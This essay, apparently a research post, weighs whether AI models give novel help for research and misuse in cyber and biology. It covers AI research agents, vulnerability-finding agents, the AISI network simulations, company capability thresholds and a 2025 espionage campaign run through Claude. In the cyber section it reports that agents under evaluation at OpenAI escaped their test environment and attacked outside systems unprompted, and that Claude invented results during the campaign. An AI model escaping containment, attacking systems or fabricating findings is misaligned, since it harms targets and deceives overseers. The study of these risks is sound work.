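In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and access to the web. The agent couldn't look up the papers' answers because they weren't online. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

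The agents did all the engineering, except that people had to fix a fault in the software that ran them. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' opening ideas were sensible, and the ideas resembled their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been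 looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' failures didn't quite match what the table of tasks would suggest. They had little trouble proposing hypotheses, though the authors had already chosen the question for them. They had trouble deciding what to do after an idea failed, when a good researcher might ask whether the experiment was too small or the question needed reframing. The models in the LabBench study had a similar weakness and often chose the wrong next step.

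The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. They haven't yet reported results for newer models, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do this kind of research.

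The experiment measures what agents can do alone, not how much sooner the authors would have finished with the same agents helping them. A researcher who checked in after the first day could have told the agent to use a larger dataset, and its competent engineering might then have been useful.

### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish measures of how much research their models do. The companies report these figures themselves and have reasons to want them to look impressive.

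In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that follows people's instructions and completes clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to a definition of routine research work. The "automated AI researcher" that the company wants by March 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

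By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

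Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

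If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

### Whether research has sped up

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed up programmers by late 2025, because the later trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most. Skilled programmers therefore seem to have gained nothing from models at about the time the Boston novices gained little, so in this case expertise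 doesn't seem to have made AI useful any sooner.

Estimates of how much AI raised researchers' productivity in 2026 differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before, though The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain was unclear. By Amdahl's law, an eightfold speed-up in coding alone would double the pace of research only if coding had been about 57% of the work. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July, using standard economic assumptions, that the code figure implies individual researchers were more than twice as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the gain, with low confidence, at about 1.55 times, against a claimed 4. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, Todd thought researchers were noticeably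 more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

The best evidence so far points to a larger effect. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its conclusions in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it called this number very uncertain.

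Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI helping people and less from fully autonomous work. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, the company roughly doubled its pace of progress with help that mostly fell short of independent research. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's safety case for ignoring how much AI might accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

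The doubling is open to doubt because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may overstate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

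Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The staff's estimate could still be consistent with the company's pace doubling. By Amdahl's law, a company whose staff did some tasks 12 times as fast would double its pace if those tasks made up about 55% of the work.

Anthropic has been more cautious about its current models. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it doesn't think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. So the company has not claimed that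 any released model has doubled its pace, and METR's estimate is higher partly because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

AI development is also an unusually favourable case because most of the work is software and a test score is often available within hours. The immunologist might get the same help with her code but still have to wait months for her animals to develop antibodies.

### What people would have done anyway

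A defender of the argument can reply that routine help saves a researcher time but doesn't change what she can do. The immunologist would have written the code herself and reached the same result later, whereas the beginner in the laboratory would never have succeeded alone. On this view, only help that gives someone a new ability should count as a threshold.

This is partly true, but some routine work would never happen without a model. Schwartz's projects included an AI check of the files behind 4,452 economics papers. At one paper a day, that would take one person about 19 years, and probably nobody would pay for it. He also probably wouldn't have taken up forest ecology without a model that could already draw on the literature. The model let him do something new, as it might for the beginner, although somebody already knew how to do each step.

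Speed can also determine whether a researcher succeeds before her funding runs out. Suppose the immunologist can test four vaccine candidates before her grant ends, each with a 1 in 20 chance of working. Her chance of finding at least one that works is about 19%. If she works 3.6 times as fast, she can test 14, and her chance rises to 51%, though her ideas are no better and the model has contributed none. This works only if a model can do the slow part of each test, so she would still test only four if that part were waiting for the animals.

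Speed matters most when there is a deadline, and the argument about misuse implies one. Suppose that a vaccine against a known threat needs four more years, and that models able to coach a novice in making that threat will arrive in two. If all the work went 3.6 times faster, the vaccine would be ready in 13 months. But if two of the four years are a clinical trial that can't be shortened, and only the rest speeds up, the vaccine would take a little over two and a half years and arrive after the models.

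The deadline may also come sooner. If the same routine help doubles the pace of AI development, the dangerous models could arrive in one year instead of two, and the immunologist would have to work four times as fast to finish in time. If the help speeds up all research equally, the order of events stays much the same, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it favours safety work only slightly. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people.

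## Attacks that need something new

Suppose a criminal wants to break into one particular bank. He knows how to exploit a collection of published software flaws, but the bank has fixed them all, so an expert couldn't help him much. He needs a flaw that nobody has reported, which puts him in roughly the same position as the immunologist.

Premise 1, that serious misuse needs only what experts already know how to do, is false for this attacker. If most dangerous attacks were like his, serious misuse would require models that can go beyond existing expertise, and there would be no reason to expect it before models can do useful research.

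Known methods stop working because defenders learn from them. Software makers fix the flaws that people report, security products recognise tools from earlier break-ins, and health services stock vaccines and antibiotics for familiar diseases. A target may also be unlike any earlier one. Companies arrange their networks differently, so even an attacker who uses only familiar techniques has to work out how to combine them for each network.

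These defences protect only the people who use them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, cites evidence that a fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. It also cites a Verizon finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025.

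An attacker who will accept any victim can look for an organisation that hasn't fixed a known flaw. Suppose 5% of organisations have left a certain flaw open. A criminal who tries 100 organisations has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), while a criminal who has to get into a particular bank has a 5% chance. Having 20 such flaws to try would raise the second criminal's chance to 64% if they were independent, but a bank that fixes one flaw promptly probably fixes the others too. How much an attacker needs something new therefore depends largely on how much he needs a particular target.

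It also depends on the kind of attack:

| Attack | What somebody already knows | What the attacker still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Using a published flaw | The flaw, and often how to exploit it | A victim who hasn't fixed it |
| Chaining known techniques | Every technique | An order that works in this network |
| Using a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) | Usually the kind of mistake | Where the mistake is in this program |
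| Using a new kind of weapon | Perhaps the underlying science | The idea, and whether it works |

### Published flaws and unknown ones

In 2024, models could exploit published flaws but could hardly find flaws for themselves. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent a web browser and a terminal and had it attack isolated copies of software with 15 real flaws. When the agent had the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once in five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models and two widely used scanning programs exploited none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the agent was probably not just recalling attacks it had read about.

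Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one flaw (7%). It correctly identified five but failed to exploit four of them, so the descriptions evidently helped it to use the flaws as well as to find them.

At the time, this was good evidence for premise 3, that models match experts before they surpass them. GPT-4 could exploit a flaw that somebody had already described, but it rarely succeeded when it had to find the flaw itself. All the flaws were already public, though, so hiding the descriptions only simulated the search for a new one.

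The gap closed within about two years. Google's Big Sleep agent reported a few zero-days in real software as early as 2024, though most models then only carried out single steps people specified. In August 2025, the finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 zero-days in open-source software that people were using, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026).

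Lbath and colleagues describe the rest of the change. In mid-2025, programmes that reward people for reporting flaws judged as genuine 72% of 886 reports from XBOW, a commercial agent. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws in code that experts had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. In October, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, reported flaws in a working product's code, and 94.5% of its reports were correct.

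These percentages are the share of reported flaws that were real, and nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to collect and score most of their evidence, though two of the researchers checked every result in the final list. Their review has not yet been peer-reviewed. Tests on prepared targets support the same conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

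### Why finding new flaws came early

Software flaws are unusually easy to check. An agent can prove that a flaw is real by triggering it, and the result is immediate. The agent can therefore make thousands of bad guesses and keep the good one, as it can with some open problems in mathematics.

A zero-day is also new only in a limited sense. Usually a programmer has made a familiar kind of mistake in a place where nobody has looked carefully enough. Someone who knows that kind of mistake can find it with enough patience, much as Schwartz's toolkit was enough to calculate integrals that nobody had calculated. So a model that only applies existing expert practice can find flaws that no expert knows about, if it can look in enough places.

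The criminal who wants to rob the bank does need something new, but models began to supply it in 2025, the year of the disappointing Boston trial. In these two fields, models provided novel help before they helped beginners, which is the opposite of what premise 3 implies.

Lbath and colleagues looked for the effects in public records. The main catalogue of software flaws gained 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But attackers did not exploit flaws sooner after publication. Among flaws that reached the US government's list of exploited flaws within 90 days of publication, the median time to reach it was two to five days in every year since 2022. Each year, 24% to 30% of these flaws were listed on or before the day of publication, which suggests that attackers were already using them.

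The records therefore suggest that most listed attacks used flaws that were already public. The true share of zero-days may be higher, because a flaw can reach the list some time after the first attack. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the lack of change may be because defenders have kept up with the extra findings, or because attackers are not yet using models on a large scale or are using them in ways that the lists miss. They found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

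In 2026, 70% of the catalogue's credits for finding flaws went to people it had never credited before, up from 51% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without an established record can now find new flaws. Some of these first-time finders are probably experienced engineers who only recently started searching their own code. But if the interpretation is even partly right, some non-experts are finding flaws that no expert had found.

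In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed them to these targets, and over days to weeks they found and exploited more unknown flaws. Hugging Face and METR confirmed this independently. OpenAI had presumably closed the known ways out of its test environment, so the escape probably needed something new, and the agents found it without help from a human attacker.

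### Long chains of known steps

An attacker inside a network still has to explore it, gain access to more of it and find what he came for. Specialists know techniques for each step, but the attacker must choose and combine them in a network he has never seen, which might seem to require some originality.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test this. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack on this network has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

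In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

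If all 32 steps were equally hard, cutting the failure rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6% would double the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%. These are failure rates after the model has corrected its own mistakes. Correcting mistakes is much easier here than in a laboratory, where a beginner may wait days to learn that a step went wrong. Models also got further when AISI let them use more computing, and were still improving at the largest amount it tried.

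None of the 32 steps requires a discovery, so the simulation supports premise 1. A long attack on an unfamiliar network needed reliability and persistence more than a new idea.

The simulations were easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection 52% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and had no success against fully hardened targets. An attacker is most likely to need something new against well-defended targets, but the simulations didn't include any, and GPT-6 Astra failed against the fully hardened ones in Irregular's tests.

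### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to break into organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

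Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a system to attacking it. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The group had little new technology. It relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, and the software it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. Claude did look for weaknesses in each target and write code to exploit them, so the group wasn't only replaying old attacks. But Anthropic attributes the campaign's power to coordinating ordinary tools and says that technical innovation mattered less.

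The attackers gained mainly speed and volume. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many intrusions. This was routine help, like the help the immunologist gets with her code, and it was useful for the same reason.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic describes the group as professional and well resourced, and a beginner might not have noticed the errors.

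The campaign is weaker evidence about what new methods would have added. Anthropic doesn't explain why the attacks on most of the 30 targets failed. Good defences may have stopped the ordinary tools, in which case a new method would have let the group do more damage. The group may also have run out of time, because Anthropic banned its accounts within about ten days.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this group with others that Anthropic had caught. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches all 13,873 actions it examined to existing entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score, 100, although several low-risk accounts used more techniques than its 30. The median account used 16. The group stood out because an AI agent joined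 the techniques into a continuous operation and made decisions as it went, and ATT&CK has no entry for this.

Researchers who sort actions into a fixed list tend to find a place for each one, so the perfect match is less striking than it sounds. Anthropic also invented the risk score, which rates how worrying a case is, not the harm done.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company was investigating, including lone individuals. Anthropic thinks commentators worry too much about AI inventing exploits and too little about attackers who work faster, against more targets, with fewer people. None of these operations used its Mythos or Fable models, so the cases don't show what the strongest models would add.

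Two details in that report suggest that AI is also making small kinds of novelty easy to produce. One suspected Russian espionage group had agents that automatically rebuilt its tools whenever security products recognised them. Anthropic also observes that being unusual no longer protects a system much, because a model can quickly work out how it is arranged. Making something slightly different used to take attackers time and skill, which helped defenders. With a capable agent, it may take very little of either.

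### Foreseeing a new danger in biology

Biology has no equivalent of triggering a flaw to see whether it is real. To test whether models can help people recognise a new biological danger, researchers need one that a few experts understand and the public doesn't, and such cases are rare.

One attack that would need new science is the release of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural cells use. Nobody has made any. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a 299-page report arguing that releasing them could be catastrophic. All 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article had at first doubted that such bacteria could flourish in the wild.

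Shortly before the report was published, Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote it, ran a study that he describes in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, an hour to predict what would happen if somebody released mirror bacteria. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two could use only web search. Esvelt scored each answer out of 100 using a marking scheme based on the report. For comparison, he also scored a 2010 magazine article on a related idea and the summaries that two models wrote after he had questioned them for 15 minutes.

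| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search | 28.5 (average) |
| Two biologists with web search only | 43.5 (average) |
| The 2010 magazine article | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The model didn't help the biologists. One group had only two people, so the difference between the first two rows means little, but neither group did clearly better than an old magazine article. Sonnet initially gave the wrong answer that the bacteria couldn't grow, and most of the participants accepted it.

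Esvelt got much more out of the same model. He tried not to give it the answers, but he kept asking it to give examples and to reconsider, and he didn't waste time on side issues. He knew there was something to find. The OpenAI researchers who heard that somebody had solved a prize problem had a similar advantage. Sonnet could apparently assemble most of the reasoning, but the biologists didn't know that its first answer was wrong or that it was worth pressing further.

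Esvelt calls the experiment a case study. He may have given hints without meaning to, copies of Sonnet did the scoring, and a determined attacker would spend more than an hour. The models tested are also old, and a newer one has probably learned about mirror bacteria from the published report. A fair test would therefore need another secret danger, and the people who know of one have good reason not to disclose it.

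Foreseeing a danger is also much easier than creating it. The biologists only had to describe what mirror bacteria would do, but an attacker would have to build them, which no laboratory can yet do. A model that passed Esvelt's test would supply an idea, but the attacker would still need the skills that the Boston novices lacked and many that nobody has.

### Agents that run specialised tools

Sandbrink distinguishes between language models, which widen access, and biological design tools, which increase the maximum possible harm. That distinction made sense when chatbots could only talk about such tools, but agents can now run them.

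Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research centre GovAI, that the same improvement in a model's coding ability helps both beginners and experts. Someone without computational training can ask an agent to use a design tool that she couldn't operate herself. An expert who can already use the tool can have agents generate and test far more designs, and may find something new.

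Agents might also help people build new design tools. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, which predicts the shapes of proteins as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Righetti and colleagues note that if agents take over much of the engineering, many more groups could build tools like this, including some for narrow and harmful purposes.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that a model can lower the barriers for beginners without advancing biology, because it only has to reduce the expertise that existing tools require. Extending what experts can do means finding biological designs that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum expects agents to contribute to both, and thinks non-experts might use them to assemble or adapt tools for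 tasks they could not have done before.

If this is right, the forecast in *AI and biological risk* that known weapons will always come before novel ones is less certain, because an agent that can run the tools for a beginner can already run them on a large scale for an expert.

A design on a computer still has to be made and tested before it is a weapon. Like the immunologist, a beginner who got a novel design from an agent would have nobody to tell her whether it worked. She would also have to make it without laboratory training. An expert is better able to make and test a design, so agents that run design tools probably help experts more than beginners, at least until robots can do the laboratory work.

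A shortage of data could also limit what the tools can do. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists spent decades and about $12 billion assembling. If a tool lacks data like this, better coding won't replace it, because someone has to do the experiments. Righetti and colleagues are unsure but think data may be a strong limit. Some narrow, harmful tasks might need very little data.

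### How much depends on novelty

Many people who work on these risks think known threats are enough to worry about. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) identifies the danger as a model that reduces the time, skill or judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. All of that information may already exist. Karnofsky's estimate that a known kind of weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 supports this view, as does the espionage campaign.

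Most cybercrime also needs no new flaw. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports that only about 31% of breaches start with a software vulnerability of any kind.

But counting attacks may understate the harm that novel ones do. In 2023, criminals used a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a program for moving files, to steal data from its users. A flaw like this can expose everyone who runs the program before any of them can fix it. If a novel attack does 100 times as much damage as a typical known one, novel attacks account for most of the harm unless known ones are at least 100 times as common. Nobody has good figures for either ratio, especially for catastrophic attacks, because there have been so few.

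Novelty seems to matter more as the scale of the harm grows, at least in biology. Known methods are enough for fraud, much espionage and attacks that kill a limited number of people. People disagree about whether a known pathogen could cause a pandemic, and a pathogen that killed everyone may require science that doesn't exist. An attacker would also have to test such a pathogen without anyone noticing.

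Novelty matters in cyberattacks too, but it gives defenders little extra time, because models can check a new flaw as easily as a solution to an Erdős problem. Models should therefore become capable of misuse and research of this kind at about the same time.

Attackers can still exploit many known flaws because nobody has fixed them. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported to them in bulk, while three companies that searched their own code with AI shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. If more organisations did the same, fewer attackers could rely on old flaws and more would need something new.

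Attackers would then have to depend on new flaws, which may not stay secret for long. An older estimate is that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. When many people search the same code with similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and some of those people will be defenders.

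## How safety policies separate known threats from novel ones

Much of the evidence on which kind of help comes first compares results from different fields, such as studies of beginners in a biology laboratory and of models that prove theorems. Developers' safety policies allow a comparison within one field. OpenAI and Anthropic each promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. In biology, both companies have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. They announce which thresholds their models have reached, so anyone can see which came first and how long the gap was. Anthropic (2026) describes Google DeepMind's policy as broadly similar to its own.

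### Two thresholds in biology

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology when it gives novices meaningful help to "create known biological or chemical threats", and the Critical level when it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds. CB-1 covers "non-novel" weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel ones.

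| Threshold | Who the user is | What the model makes possible | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | Strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a novel threat, or making a regulated or novel agent without human help | No further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
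| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a non-novel weapon, and using it | Filters, access controls and security measures |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from top universities | Developing a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, on a wider range of uses |

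Each company's higher threshold differs from its lower one in the user as well as the threat. Neither company has a threshold for helping experts with known weapons, the kind of help that *AI and biological risk* placed first, so a model could give trained biologists that help for some time before either company had to announce anything.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 also differ in the scale of harm. CB-2 concerns weapons whose effects would be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Karnofsky thought a known weapon could plausibly cause damage on that scale, so some of the most serious cases may fall under CB-1.

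Both companies fix the year of comparison, so the baseline for uplift doesn't rise with each new model. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world in which the best AI models people had were those of 2023.

CB-2 concerns new weapons, but a model can reach it by matching the best living experts, as in Karnofsky's "advanced" tripwire, without surpassing them. Anthropic has in mind a few hundred specialists, and the model only has to do the work of one of them. A model that could do the work of a leading weapons specialist could probably also do the work of a leading vaccine specialist, which would greatly help a team that couldn't hire one. In biology, the threshold for novel weapons is therefore close to a threshold for useful research.

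### The revision of May 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By the spring of 2026 the threshold concerned novel weapons, and a model would reach it if it could "significantly help threat actors". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the earlier wording focused on "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". On 26 May, Anthropic replaced this with the test about substituting for scarce specialists, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

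If a model lets a well-funded team finish four years of work in one, but the team still needs a leading specialist, the model would probably have met the old definition but doesn't meet the new one.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card when it had raised the threshold. Anthropic's own list of changes to the policy uses the word "revises", which is more accurate.

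The old wording was worth replacing because almost any capable model helps a skilled team to some extent, and nobody had said how much help was significant. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished.

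The new wording makes the comparison more definite, but testing it directly would mean watching a team try to develop a novel weapon, so Anthropic has to rely on indirect evidence.

For Claude Opus 4.8, released around the time of the revision, Anthropic relied largely on a comparison with Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already assessed. The second critic points out that the comparison works only if Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos Preview at anything relevant, but it did better on two of the chemical and biological tests. Anthropic discounted those results. The trial of Mythos Preview with 33 biologists fits the conclusion that the model couldn't replace a specialist, but the participants only wrote plans and were not necessarily the kind of team CB-2 describes.

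### Thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research

OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks don't separate known threats from novel ones the way its levels for biology do. A model can reach High by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", some of which will be flaws that nobody had reported. To reach Critical, it has to produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy against such targets. A model may therefore do something new at either level, but to reach Critical it mainly has to succeed against stronger defences with less help.

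The third field OpenAI tracks is AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The definition doesn't require the model to discover anything, and such an assistant mostly applies existing expert practice. OpenAI chose this level as a warning that AI development might be starting to accelerate, not as a general measure of useful research. Still, the definition fits oddly with premise 2, because OpenAI was looking for the first important effect of AI on research and described work that thousands of engineers already do.

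The Critical threshold in this field requires either a superhuman research scientist or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has two parts. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which requires growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the pace.

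In July 2026, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so a model could be extremely useful to researchers and still fall short of it. The Claude Opus 5 system card, from the same month, reports that the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers.

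### When the companies declared each level

| Date | Field | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Biology | Anthropic turns on the safeguards it now promises for CB-1 |
| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI begins to apply High, starting with ChatGPT agent |
| February 2026 | Cyber | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time |
| August 2026 | Cyber | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra |
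| September 2026 | Cyber | OpenAI declares that GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical |
| September 2026 | Biology | Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached |
| November 2026 | Cyber | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical |

Some of these decisions are precautionary. In June 2025, while preparing for models to reach its High capability level in biology, OpenAI said its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. The next month, it applied that level to a model without definite evidence that the model could help a novice. Anthropic also says it turned on safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

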